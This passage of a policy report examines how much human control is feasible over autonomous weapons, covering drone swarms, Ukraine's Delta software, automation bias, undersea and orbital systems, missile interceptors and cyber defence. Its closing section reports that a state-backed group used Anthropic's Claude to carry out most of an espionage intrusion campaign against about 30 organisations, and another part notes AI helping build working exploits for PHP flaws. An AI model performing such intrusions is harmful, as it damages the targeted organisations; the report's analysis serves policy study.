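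It is hard to tell how common these attacks are. Ukraine's Arms Monitor relays a figure of more than 100,000 combat missions with Swarmer's technology since April 2024, but many of those missions may have involved a single drone. Another issue notes that some defence outlets describe Ukrainian swarming as still in testing, while others treat it as established. Swarm drones cost more than ordinary ones, which could limit how many Ukraine buys.

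Supply units have found a simpler way to save labour. Texty.org.ua's *Ціла група дронів одночасно* (2026), citing the defence ministry, describes software that plots collision-free routes for several cargo drones, which an operator launches one after another. The drones fly to the chosen area without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only at the end. One battalion doubled its deliveries in a month.

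A central program can plan all the routes without the drones coordinating with each other, so this is not necessarily a swarm. But launching the drones in sequence keeps them from needing the operator at the same time. If each flight takes 20 minutes and the manual stage takes two, one person can handle eleven drones that arrive two minutes apart. An attacker may not want that spacing, since drones that arrive together are harder to shoot down.

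### How a swarm divides its work, and what jamming does to it

Swarm members can divide targets among themselves by auction. Suppose drone A is 2 km from a truck and 3 km from a gun, while drone B is 3 km from the truck and 7 km from the gun. If the nearest drone takes the truck, A gets it and B has to fly 7 km to the gun, for a total of 9 km. In a better auction, each drone bids the extra distance it would have to fly if it lost. Losing the truck would add 1 km to A's flight and 4 km to B's, so B wins the truck, A takes the gun, and they fly a total of 6 km. If the enemy shoots down A, the remaining drones can hold another auction for the gun.

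Auctions require drones to exchange messages, and the number of messages can grow quickly as a swarm gets larger. If every drone communicates with every other, three drones have 3 links, eight have 28 and a hundred have 4,950. Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

A swarm can avoid most of this traffic by using local rules, under which each drone reacts only to its neighbours. The drones in Hunt and colleagues' experiment used a classic set of rules: keep a safe distance, match the neighbours' heading and stay near the group. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a rule for searching an area, which researchers tried at an earlier OFFSET experiment. The operator uses a tablet to mark the places that matter most. Each drone then keeps moving so that the time the swarm has spent in each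 place better matches the operator's priorities.

Links between drones are harder to jam than the link to a distant pilot because they are much shorter, so the signal arrives stronger. One drone can also act as a relay. In a test in Oklahoma that the American company Shield AI announced in 2026, a V-BAT drone flew high and passed orders to faster attack drones when jamming blocked their direct link to the ground. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reports that the company's software also reassigned targets among the drones in flight without human involvement.

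A strong enough jammer nearby can still break the links. Vehicles that depend on a central dispatcher then get no new tasks. A swarm that assigns tasks by auction may split into two groups that hold separate auctions and send drones to the same target. Swarms that follow local rules are affected least. Under the OFFSET search rule, each drone would at worst search as well as it would alone.

A split swarm is also harder to stop. If the commander cancels a target because civilians have appeared, only the drones still in contact receive the order. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether a cut-off drone turns back or attacks, and that decision may matter more than how well the swarm shares its targets.

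### Delta and the software above the drones

Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone, according to CSIS, and its units need to know which aircraft overhead are their own and which units are already attacking which targets. Orchestration software merges sensor data and assigns tasks across many drones and weapons. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, is the leading example in use, although published descriptions emphasize sharing information more than assigning targets.

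Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. Its developers added functions as units asked for them, including tools to keep drones out of one another's way, identify friendly forces, stream video with AI analysis and send secure messages. It takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians, who send reports through a chatbot. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod.

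The United States wants something similar for its growing drone fleet. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and its partners launched a $100 million prize challenge for software to assign tasks to many kinds of autonomous vehicle and coordinate them. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the programme had advanced by November. A Navy SEAL who helps run the effort said it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations".

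Delta shows people what is happening, and a commander still decides whether to strike. None of the functions CSIS lists for Delta requires the software to order an attack. CSIS expects orchestration software to eventually go from detecting a target to choosing a weapon and using it.

### Whether targeting software is itself a weapon

In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon should treat such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. The official definition depends on the operator's role and doesn't specify what the system is made of, but officials tend to apply it to the drone itself. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets on its own, whether it is built into a munition or runs as software that commands one.

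Suppose a program watches video from scout drones, picks out a truck and sends an FPV drone with a simple tracker to hit it. The FPV can only follow a target that something else has chosen, so a reviewer who looked at it alone would see the same semi-autonomous weapon that Ukrainian pilots use today. The program has no warhead, so it may not get a weapons review. Together they select and engage a target without a person, which a review of the drone alone would miss.

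But the existing definition may already cover the combination. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons plus the related equipment needed to operate them, which could reasonably include the program that picks the truck. If so, officials need to apply the existing rule to the whole system, and a new definition would add little.

The proposal's formal definition keeps the words "selecting and engaging", but Bondar and Mande then describe a broader scope, saying the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that includes an agent that schedules ammunition deliveries or plots a route around bad weather. Delta grew by adding one application after another, and if every update to software of this kind needed a weapons review, either the updates would stop or the reviews would become a formality.

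A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. It would cover the part of the software that picks targets and orders attacks, and would require testers to examine that part together with the drones it commands. A shared map would stay outside the rule until someone connected it to that part. For a tool-only limit of Aguirre's kind, the orchestration layer, which directs the whole force, deserves more attention than the drones. It has to handle many kinds of task, so it comes much closer to combining autonomy, generality and intelligence than a very narrow system such as a tracker that follows a truck.

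### Approving a mission instead of each attack

A commander with a hundred drones may be tempted to approve the whole mission at the start. Whether that counts as human control depends on what the order leaves open. When a Ukrainian operator sends three drones against one Russian position, a person has chosen the target, and it matters little which drone drops its bomb first. An order to destroy any military vehicle in a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours leaves nearly all the choices to software. The commander has set the area and the time limit, but has not checked whether each vehicle is military or who is standing next to it.

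Commanders have long approved artillery barrages without seeing where each shell lands. They can assess the danger beforehand by finding out who is in the target area, because a shell goes roughly where the gunner aimed it. With a drone swarm that searches for targets, the danger also depends on the software's errors, which commanders can know only from tests in similar conditions.

Requiring a person to approve each target is not a complete answer either, because people tend to accept what a computer suggests and overlook what it fails to flag, which is known as automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without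 one. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about two-thirds of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a larger study that was closer to the military problem than laboratory experiments on students. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the best informed. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make operators trust it more.

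Time pressure makes checking even harder. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examine targets independently. If the report is right, a person approved each target but exercised little judgement.

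Proper review would need more people, though perhaps not many. Suppose a careful check takes one minute, and a hundred drones each find a target within the same ten minutes. Ten reviewers could check them all. With a few more people to launch the drones and plan the mission, the total would still be a small fraction of the 300 to 600 that CSIS's count implies. Most of the labour saving comes from automating the flying, so an army could keep human approval of every target and lose little of that saving.

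The ten reviewers would need pictures clear enough to judge by, which OFFSET's video feeds could not provide. They would also need a reason to disagree with the software. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Adding reviewers does not help, however, if jamming stops the pictures from reaching them. The commander then has to call off the attack, send drones only against targets that someone chose before launch, or let the swarm choose its own targets.

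## Undersea vehicles and spacecraft that operate out of contact

A submarine loses contact with its commander just by diving, whereas a drone swarm usually loses contact because an enemy is jamming it. Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert* reports that Sam Tangredi, a retired captain at the US Naval War College, thinks uncrewed systems will need to make lethal decisions without direct human input in wartime. If physics really prevents a person from approving an attack under water or in orbit, a tool-only limit would effectively ban armed uncrewed vehicles there.

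### What gets through seawater

Salt water conducts electricity, so a radio wave drives currents in it and quickly loses its energy as heat. Engineers measure the loss by skin depth, the distance over which the wave's strength falls to about 37 per cent. For seawater it is roughly

δ = 250 / √f

where δ is in metres and f is the frequency in hertz. At 100 MHz, near the FM radio band, the skin depth is 2.5 cm. At 20 kHz it is 1.8 m, and at 76 Hz it is 29 m. Ten skin depths weaken a signal about 22,000 times, so only very low frequencies reach a submerged vehicle at all.

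| Channel | Reach | Data rate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low frequency radio (3–30 kHz) | Thousands of km, down to a few tens of metres | About 300 bits a second | Works only from shore to vehicle |
| Extremely low frequency radio (such as 76 Hz) | Thousands of km, down to hundreds of metres | A few characters a minute | Works only from shore to vehicle |
| Sound | Tens of km, sometimes much more | Tens to thousands of bits a second | Slow, and an enemy can hear it |
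| Blue-green light | About 100 m in clear water | Millions of bits a second | Needs a partner close by |
| Ordinary radio from a mast or buoy | Worldwide by satellite | Ample | Exposes the vehicle |

The two low-frequency channels are one-way because the transmitting antennas are far too large for a submarine to carry. A very low frequency antenna can cover square kilometres. The United States shut down its 76 Hz transmitters in 2004.

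Sound travels at about 1,500 m/s in seawater. A message to a vehicle 150 km away takes 100 seconds, so a question and its answer take 200 seconds, plus however long the operator needs to think. Most acoustic equipment has a much shorter range. JANUS, NATO's standard for sending digital messages by sound, works at up to 28 km, where the round trip takes 37 seconds.

The low data rate matters more than the delay. At JANUS's basic rate of about 80 bits a second, a report of a ship's position, course, speed and probable type takes a second or two to send, while a small 100-kilobyte picture takes nearly three hours. An officer could therefore answer yes or no in time, but would have to rely on the vehicle's identification of what it had found. Sending the report would also reveal the vehicle's rough position to anyone listening.

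### Ghost Shark, Guardian and Orca

Ghost Shark is a large uncrewed submarine that the American company Anduril developed with Australia's navy and defence scientists. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) announced a five-year contract worth A$1.7 billion, about US$1.3 billion at 2026 rates. The department's press conference transcript *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (2025) puts the initial order "in the dozens", with the first delivery due in January 2026. The vehicle fits in a shipping container and can set out from a wharf. Its exact range is secret, but Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, suggested in the department's *National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program, Ghost Shark* (2024) that it might operate thousands of kilometres from Australia.

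Ghost Shark now carries weapons. *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (eNCA, 2026) reports that Conroy announced three approved payloads on 19 October: up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and Altius aerial drones that can form swarms for reconnaissance and strikes. *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (Arthur, 2026) identifies the drones as Altius-600 loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. The announcement did not cover who approves an attack.

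A mine waits under water, where its owner can barely reach it, but an Altius aerial drone has to leave the water to fly, and then radio works again. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time*, describe a video of a 12-tube launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise. If either mast carries a satellite antenna, an officer in Australia could approve the launch and perhaps each drone's target. Commanders may still prefer radio silence, even though seawater would not prevent contact.

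Other vehicles stay under for much longer. The Guardian, a fuel-cell vehicle from the Canadian company Cellula Robotics, has a range of 5,000 km and can stay submerged for 45 days, according to Strachan's *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (2026). If both figures describe the same voyage, it averages about 2.5 knots, slower than a brisk walk. At that speed, it cannot chase a ship and has to wait where ships are likely to pass. Strachan proposes it for surveillance, not attack.

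Boeing's Orca, which the US Navy ordered mainly to lay mines, recharges its batteries with a diesel engine that needs air. The Navy received the first test vehicle in December 2023. Going by Boeing's figures, the earlier prototype could travel about 12,000 km, but only about 280 km on one battery charge. At 3 knots, a vehicle like that has to come up about every two days to recharge, and its operators could send it orders each time.

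All these vehicles have to steer, hold their depth and avoid obstacles by themselves. They also have to navigate without GPS, because its signals cannot penetrate the water either. If a vehicle's position estimate drifts by 0.2 per cent of the distance travelled, it will be 2 km out after 1,000 km. The vehicle can correct the error by surfacing for a GPS fix or by matching the seabed to a stored map.

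### A mine that chose its own targets

In 1979, the US Navy fielded a weapon designed to wait in deep water and attack submarines without human approval. CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was a torpedo in an anchored capsule that aircraft, ships or submarines could lay. Its sonar listened for passing vessels, and its computer compared their sounds with those it was built to recognise. When the computer classified a vessel as a hostile submarine within range, the capsule released the torpedo, which homed in on the target. CAPTOR could wait for weeks or months, and it stayed in service until 2001.

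*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) classes the CAPTOR mine as an autonomous weapon. But Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, considers the risk of it hitting the wrong target extremely low, because it ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects deep under water, and allied submarines knew where the minefields were. The VP-4 Association, a US patrol squadron's veterans' group, also describes the mine's torpedo as modified to attack only submerged targets.

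Work contrasts CAPTOR with LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that the Pentagon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought it too likely to attack the wrong target, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have let a person intervene, but it would have raised the cost, and the enemy could have attacked the link.

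LOCAAS could search about 160 km². CAPTOR's torpedo could reach about 7.3 km, so the mine covered a similar area, about 167 km², but could threaten it for months instead of minutes. CAPTOR was therefore at least as permissive in area and time. It was safer because almost nothing within its range could be mistaken for a Soviet submarine, whereas a missile launcher can resemble a lorry, and lorries are common.

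The deep sea is also busier than it was in 1979. Survey companies and navies now run many uncrewed vehicles there, and a modern CAPTOR would have to recognise those too. Surface targets are even harder to identify. In one of Strachan's scenarios, US Marines send strike vehicles into a strategic waterway to "autonomously engage enemy surface traffic", but merchant ships and ferries use such waterways too.

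The Pentagon's autonomy directive, as reproduced in Scharre (2023), exempts mines, which are among the clearest cases of weapons that operate out of contact. Australia has to set its own rules for Ghost Shark's mines.

### Four ways to keep a person involved under water

Seawater makes continuous control difficult, but many heavy torpedoes trail a thin wire or optical fibre back to the submarine that fired them, so the crew can steer them during the run. Ukraine's fibre-optic drones use the same solution. The link works over tens of kilometres, so a crewed submarine has to stay close to the enemy, and navies want uncrewed vessels in large part to avoid that.

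A commander can instead give permission before the vehicle leaves. This costs little in stealth because nobody needs to transmit anything, but the permission becomes vaguer with time. If a ship can move at speed v in any direction, then after time t it could be anywhere in an area of

A = π(vt)²

A ship moving at 15 knots could be anywhere within an area of about 2,400 km² after an hour and 1.4 million km² after a day. In the 1980s, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which Work describes, dealt with this problem by flying to where the launching crew expected the enemy ship to be, then searching the area the ship could have reached since launch. A missile flight lasts minutes, so the crew could still intend the missile for a particular ship. For a vehicle that spends 45 days under water, permission to attack a moving ship usually has to name a type of ship, unless the vehicle can recognize a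 particular ship by its sound.

Britain uses an extreme form of advance permission for its nuclear missile submarines. Each prime minister writes letters of last resort, which tell the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. But a person on board must open the letter and can judge whether the conditions for using it have been met. An uncrewed vehicle would need those conditions written as software.

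Limits on area and time make advance permission safer. A 1907 Hague convention set a precedent by forbidding unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the person who laid them losing control of them. A modern vehicle could have a similar limit, such as permission to attack submarines in one stretch of deep water for ten days, after which it disarms itself. Planners have to allow for navigation error, so if the vehicle's position may be off by 2 km, its zone must be at least 2 km from a shipping lane. The military loses targets that cross the boundary or arrive after the permission expires, and it has to send replacements or renew the permission.

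Commanders could renew the vehicle's orders by very low frequency radio. The vehicle could rise at set times to within a few tens of metres of the surface, trail a wire antenna and listen. An authenticated order of 300 bits would take about a second to arrive, and Australia already has a suitable shore transmitter. The vehicle could also receive an order to stop, for instance because of a ceasefire. However, an enemy could destroy the shore transmitter. If the vehicles are designed to disarm when the signal stops, that one strike could disable the whole fleet, and if they are designed to fight on, nobody could call them off.

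The strictest rule would require the vehicle to surface and ask permission before each attack. It may have enough time to do so. Suppose its weapon has a range of 7 km, and a ship travelling at 15 knots will pass 3 km away. The ship will be in range for about 12.6 km of its course, or 27 minutes. Rising from 200 m at one metre a second takes a little over three minutes, which leaves more than 20 minutes for a report, a decision and a reply.

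Surfacing makes the vehicle easier to detect. A mast 3 km from a warship is likely to show up on radar or be seen by a lookout, and even a brief satellite transmission can give away the vehicle's position. The warship can then turn away or attack first. Unarmed merchant ships pose less danger to the vehicle, and a human check matters most for them. A navy could therefore require a human check before attacks on surface targets and give limited advance permission for attacks on submarines in deep water.

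An undersea vehicle can reduce its exposure by sending a smaller one to the surface to communicate. In another of Strachan's scenarios, a large vehicle on patrol detects the sound of a submarine and releases a miniature vehicle, which swims to the surface and sends a compressed report over the horizon. A patrol aircraft crew then decides whether to drop torpedoes. Cellula Robotics and the British firm ecoSUB demonstrated this kind of release in 2022. The large vehicle stays hidden and people still decide whether to attack, but each report may use up a miniature vehicle, and the aircraft has to be close enough to arrive in time.

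Surface vehicles do not have this problem. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) describes a trial in which a person identified a target as a threat and authorised the attack before software fired the boat's gun. BAE said the system scored direct hits from about a kilometre away, while a former Royal Marine firing manually had to get within about 500 m. Nearly all the gain came from better aiming, so requiring a person's approval reduced performance very little. *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (MarineLink, 2026) reports simulated attacks on ships by small undersea vehicles launched from an uncrewed boat off California. In such attacks, a person could pick the ship just before launch, much as with a torpedo.

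How much autonomy undersea weapons get may depend as much on the political situation as on the difficulty of communicating underwater. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, senior US officials facing a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would probably restrict autonomous weapons to missions such as intelligence collection or laying advanced smart mines, because of the risk of escalation. Sinking the wrong ship in a blockade could start a war, so a human check might matter more than keeping the vehicle hidden. The exception for smart mines suggests that even cautious officials are used to weapons that wait and attack on their own.

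### Delays and contact gaps in orbit

Spacecraft are much easier to reach than undersea vehicles because radio travels easily through empty space. A signal from the ground takes less than two thousandths of a second to reach a satellite 500 km overhead, about 0.12 seconds to reach one in geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 km up, and about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. The delay makes steering by hand awkward near the Moon, but none of these delays prevents a person from approving an attack.

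A satellite in low orbit is out of contact with any one ground station most of the time. At 500 km, it circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and stays above a station's horizon for at most 11 or 12 minutes. Five passes a day averaging eight minutes allow 40 minutes of contact, less than 3 per cent of the time. More ground stations reduce the gaps, and relay satellites can close them almost entirely by passing signals round the globe. An enemy could jam or destroy the relays, so a military satellite still needs instructions for what to do if it receives no signal.

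Satellites already manoeuvre by themselves on a large scale, mainly to avoid collisions. SpaceX reported that its Starlink satellites made more than 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or about 800 a day. The main reason to automate them is to save labour rather than time. Warnings usually come hours or days ahead, and changing a satellite's speed by only one centimetre a second half a day before a possible collision shifts it about 1.3 km along its orbit. People would have time to approve any single manoeuvre, but approving 800 a day would take a large staff and add little, since a mistaken manoeuvre usually wastes only a little fuel.

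Weapons in orbit make mistakes much more serious. In September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced weapons in orbit for "space control", which generally means protecting one's own use of space and denying it to an enemy (U.S. Space Force, *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons*, 2026). A weapon that has to move close to another satellite will often take hours or days to get there, leaving plenty of time to ask a person, but a jammer or laser already within range could act at once.

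### Three minutes to stop a missile

Space-based interceptors have the tightest time limit. They are the most contentious element of Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Trump began in his second term. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes them as satellites designed to ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning. At that stage, a missile is bright and easy to track, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys. A solid-fuelled intercontinental missile's engines burn for only about three minutes.

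Part of that time goes on detecting the launch and calculating a track, and part on the interceptor's flight. The distance an interceptor can cover is roughly

r = v × (T − d − h)

where v is its speed relative to its original orbit, T is the burn time, d is the time to detect and track the missile, and h is the time a person takes to approve the shot. Any second spent on approval shortens the interceptor's reach, so the defender has to put more interceptors in orbit to leave no gaps.

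The figures in the table are for a burn of 180 seconds, 45 seconds for detection and tracking, and an interceptor speed of 4 km/s. The last column is the area of a sphere 500 km above the Earth divided by the area one interceptor can reach.

| Time for human approval | Reach | Interceptors to cover the globe once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 km | about 650 |
| 10 s | 500 km | about 760 |
| 30 s | 420 km | about 1,070 |
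| 60 s | 300 km | about 2,100 |

These numbers are minimums because real coverage would need to overlap. If an enemy launches ten missiles together from the same area, the defender needs about ten times as many interceptors, or about 6,500 with no delay for human approval. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) is consistent with that figure and reports that the constellation does not yet exist. For the same ten-missile launch, waiting 30 seconds for approval would add more than 4,000 satellites, and waiting a minute would add more than 14,000.

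A person can approve each shot, but the cost rises steeply with the time allowed. Allowing ten seconds, barely enough to read an alert, would add about 17 per cent to the constellation. Better tracking could recover some of that time. *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* (Dinner, 2026) describes one purchase of tracking satellites. If satellites detect and track a missile ten seconds sooner, the defender can either give a person those seconds to decide or buy fewer interceptors, and budget pressure favours buying fewer interceptors.

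Giving permission in advance is much cheaper. Commanders could keep the interceptors switched off in normal times and arm them for a few hours in a crisis, against missiles rising from a named region, much as a ship's crew switches a Phalanx gun to automatic. But this requires some warning, which a surprise attack might not give. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026) reports that the programme's first phase focuses on defending against a strike meant to kill American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state. The need to deter a strike on the leadership is a reason to keep the defence armed all the time and to give someone other than the president authority over it.

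A constantly armed system would have to tell missiles from other rockets within seconds. Satellite launches and crewed flights also produce bright plumes, and early in the ascent their paths can look much like a missile's. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Yeltsin had several minutes to see where the rocket was going, but an interceptor that has to hit a missile while its engines are still burning would have to launch much sooner.

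## Cyber attack and defence at machine speed

Defending a computer network, like missile defence, can leave people only minutes or seconds to approve a response, but it needs much more general software. A drone's guidance module needs one or two narrow skills, such as following a patch of pixels. A hacker in an unfamiliar network and a defender trying to remove the hacker both have to work out what is there, make a plan, write code and change the plan when it fails. Software that can do all this without help is a general-purpose agent. It has all three of Aguirre's properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence), so even the looser kind of tool-only limit would cover it.

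Narrow autonomous weapons exist in cyber operations too. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone approving each new victim. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a worm aimed at Ukraine. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, it brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. It then spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, some of it to Russian companies. Like a naval mine, a worm such as NotPetya acts alone, but it can only do what its programmers wrote. An AI agent that meets an unexpected defence can look for another way in, which makes it more useful to an armed force and harder to keep within limits.

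### The defender's loop

Defenders go through five steps, some of which already run without anyone's approval.

| Step | What it involves | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Spotting activity that looks like an attack | Software |
| Diagnose | Checking that the alarm is real and how far the intruder got | Software sorts the alarms, analysts judge the serious ones |
| Isolate | Cutting off a machine or locking an account | Software for ordinary laptops, often a person for important servers |
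| Patch | Writing a fix and installing it | People review the fix. Phones and browsers often install it automatically, while people schedule it on many servers |
| Test | Checking that the fix works and breaks nothing else | Software runs the tests, a person signs off |

The first three steps are a race against the intruder. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second. In the criminal intrusions it tracked in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike used to advise its customers to detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and remove the intruder within sixty. The average breakout time was then nearly two hours, so a team that met the target would usually remove the intruder before it reached a second machine. At the 2025 average,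 the intruder would reach a second machine about half an hour before that team had finished.

Delay costs even more against a program that spreads by itself. If the number of infected machines doubles every T seconds, a person who takes t seconds to approve a response multiplies that number by

2^(t/T)

until the worm starts to run out of machines. Researchers who studied Slammer, a worm from 2003, measured an early doubling time of about 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 130 while someone spends a minute deciding.

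Patching usually takes much longer. Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, found that attackers took an average of 32 days to exploit a newly patched flaw in 2021 and 2022, but only five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 survey of breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in internet-facing equipment such as firewalls, and completely fixed only 54 per cent of them. Organisations probably spend much of that month testing patches and waiting for a time when an outage would do little harm.

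### When the defence shuts down the wrong machine

Security software can isolate a suspicious machine within seconds, but a false alarm can then do the attacker's work. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss if the defender ignores a real attack, and C the cost of cutting off a healthy machine. On average, it is cheaper to isolate the machine without asking when

p > C / (C + L)

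For a laptop, C might be $200 and L $100,000, so automatic isolation pays even if only one alarm in 500 is real. For the server that handles a bank's card payments, C might be $5 million and L $20 million. Isolation would then pay only if an alarm were at least 20 per cent likely to be real, and many are not. An attacker who learns what triggers isolation could also set it off and get the bank to close its own payment system.

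Faulty security software has caused outages on this scale. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus program to classify a core Windows file as a virus and remove it, which disabled computers around the world. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

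Isolating a laptop is much easier to reverse, since someone can reconnect it in a moment. That is a good reason to let software take steps on its own when people can easily undo them, and to require human approval for the rest.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Defenders have more time if they find a flaw before any attacker does. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran a competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), the first systematic study of the results, calls it the largest competition so far for "fully autonomous" systems of this kind.

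In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 per cent and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

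DARPA also gives a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of each successful submission, which could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists or an assessment of a bug report, so it is not the cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they patched, planted and real. A single team would probably have paid less per flaw, because the seven teams duplicated much of one another's work.

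All 11 patches for real flaws were in Java software. The systems also found six real flaws in C code, which makes up much of the world's operating systems, but patched none of them. They had repaired planted flaws about equally well in both languages, so the planted flaws may have been easier to fix than real ones, although six is a small sample. AI models have also improved a great deal since August 2025.

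### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Patching a widely used program is harder than earning points for a patch in a competition, because other people's software depends on how the program behaves. PHP, a programming language, runs on roughly 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

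A developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team worked on several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody had found a practical way to attack the flaw, and the team made decisions by consensus, so the work repeatedly stalled. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

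AI made the PHP flaw urgent to fix. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to help develop working attacks. Calif reported the problem on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. PHP's developers made it their top priority and eventually worked through weekends, but the fix still took 71 days. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that everyone involved tried to keep the flaws secret in the meantime because current models can quickly turn news of a flaw into an attack. Word leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the developers published the fixes the next day.

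Attackers had started even earlier. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, gives counts from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites:

- thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement
- tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it
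- hundreds of thousands within two hours
- millions by the next day.

Most of these attempts seem to have failed. By 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attack, and a senior German official said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported some successful attacks later that month. On 30 October, Whittaker concluded that website owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

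They had little time. One security researcher said their team had built a working attack in less than a day. Another took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that someone had baited with $2,000 in Bitcoin, according to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026). Deniz, a web developer, needed up to 24 hours to secure more than 300 websites, even with a list of every server's PHP version and automated upgrades ready beforehand. A determined attacker could have reached some of those sites first. Many owners instead switched their sites off until the fix arrived, and Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, accepting C in the earlier formula.

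Requiring human approval probably delayed the fix very little in this case. Before August, work stalled mainly because the team could not agree how to repair a flaw that seemed to pose no practical danger. After that, the main difficulty was changing code that nearly every PHP request uses. Even if a system had drafted a patch in 45 minutes, people would still have had to decide which extensions they were willing to break.

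The developers had no such head start on the next flaw, which became public two days after the October fixes, Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. They were still preparing the patch on 19 November, almost four weeks later. As a stopgap, owners could turn off the affected feature, which PHP had already advised them to do.

### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

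In the best-documented campaign, the attackers kept people in charge of the main decisions, although attackers worry less about breaking other people's systems and might be expected to let agents act without supervision. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the campaign, which the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

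Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and the review took five to twenty minutes.

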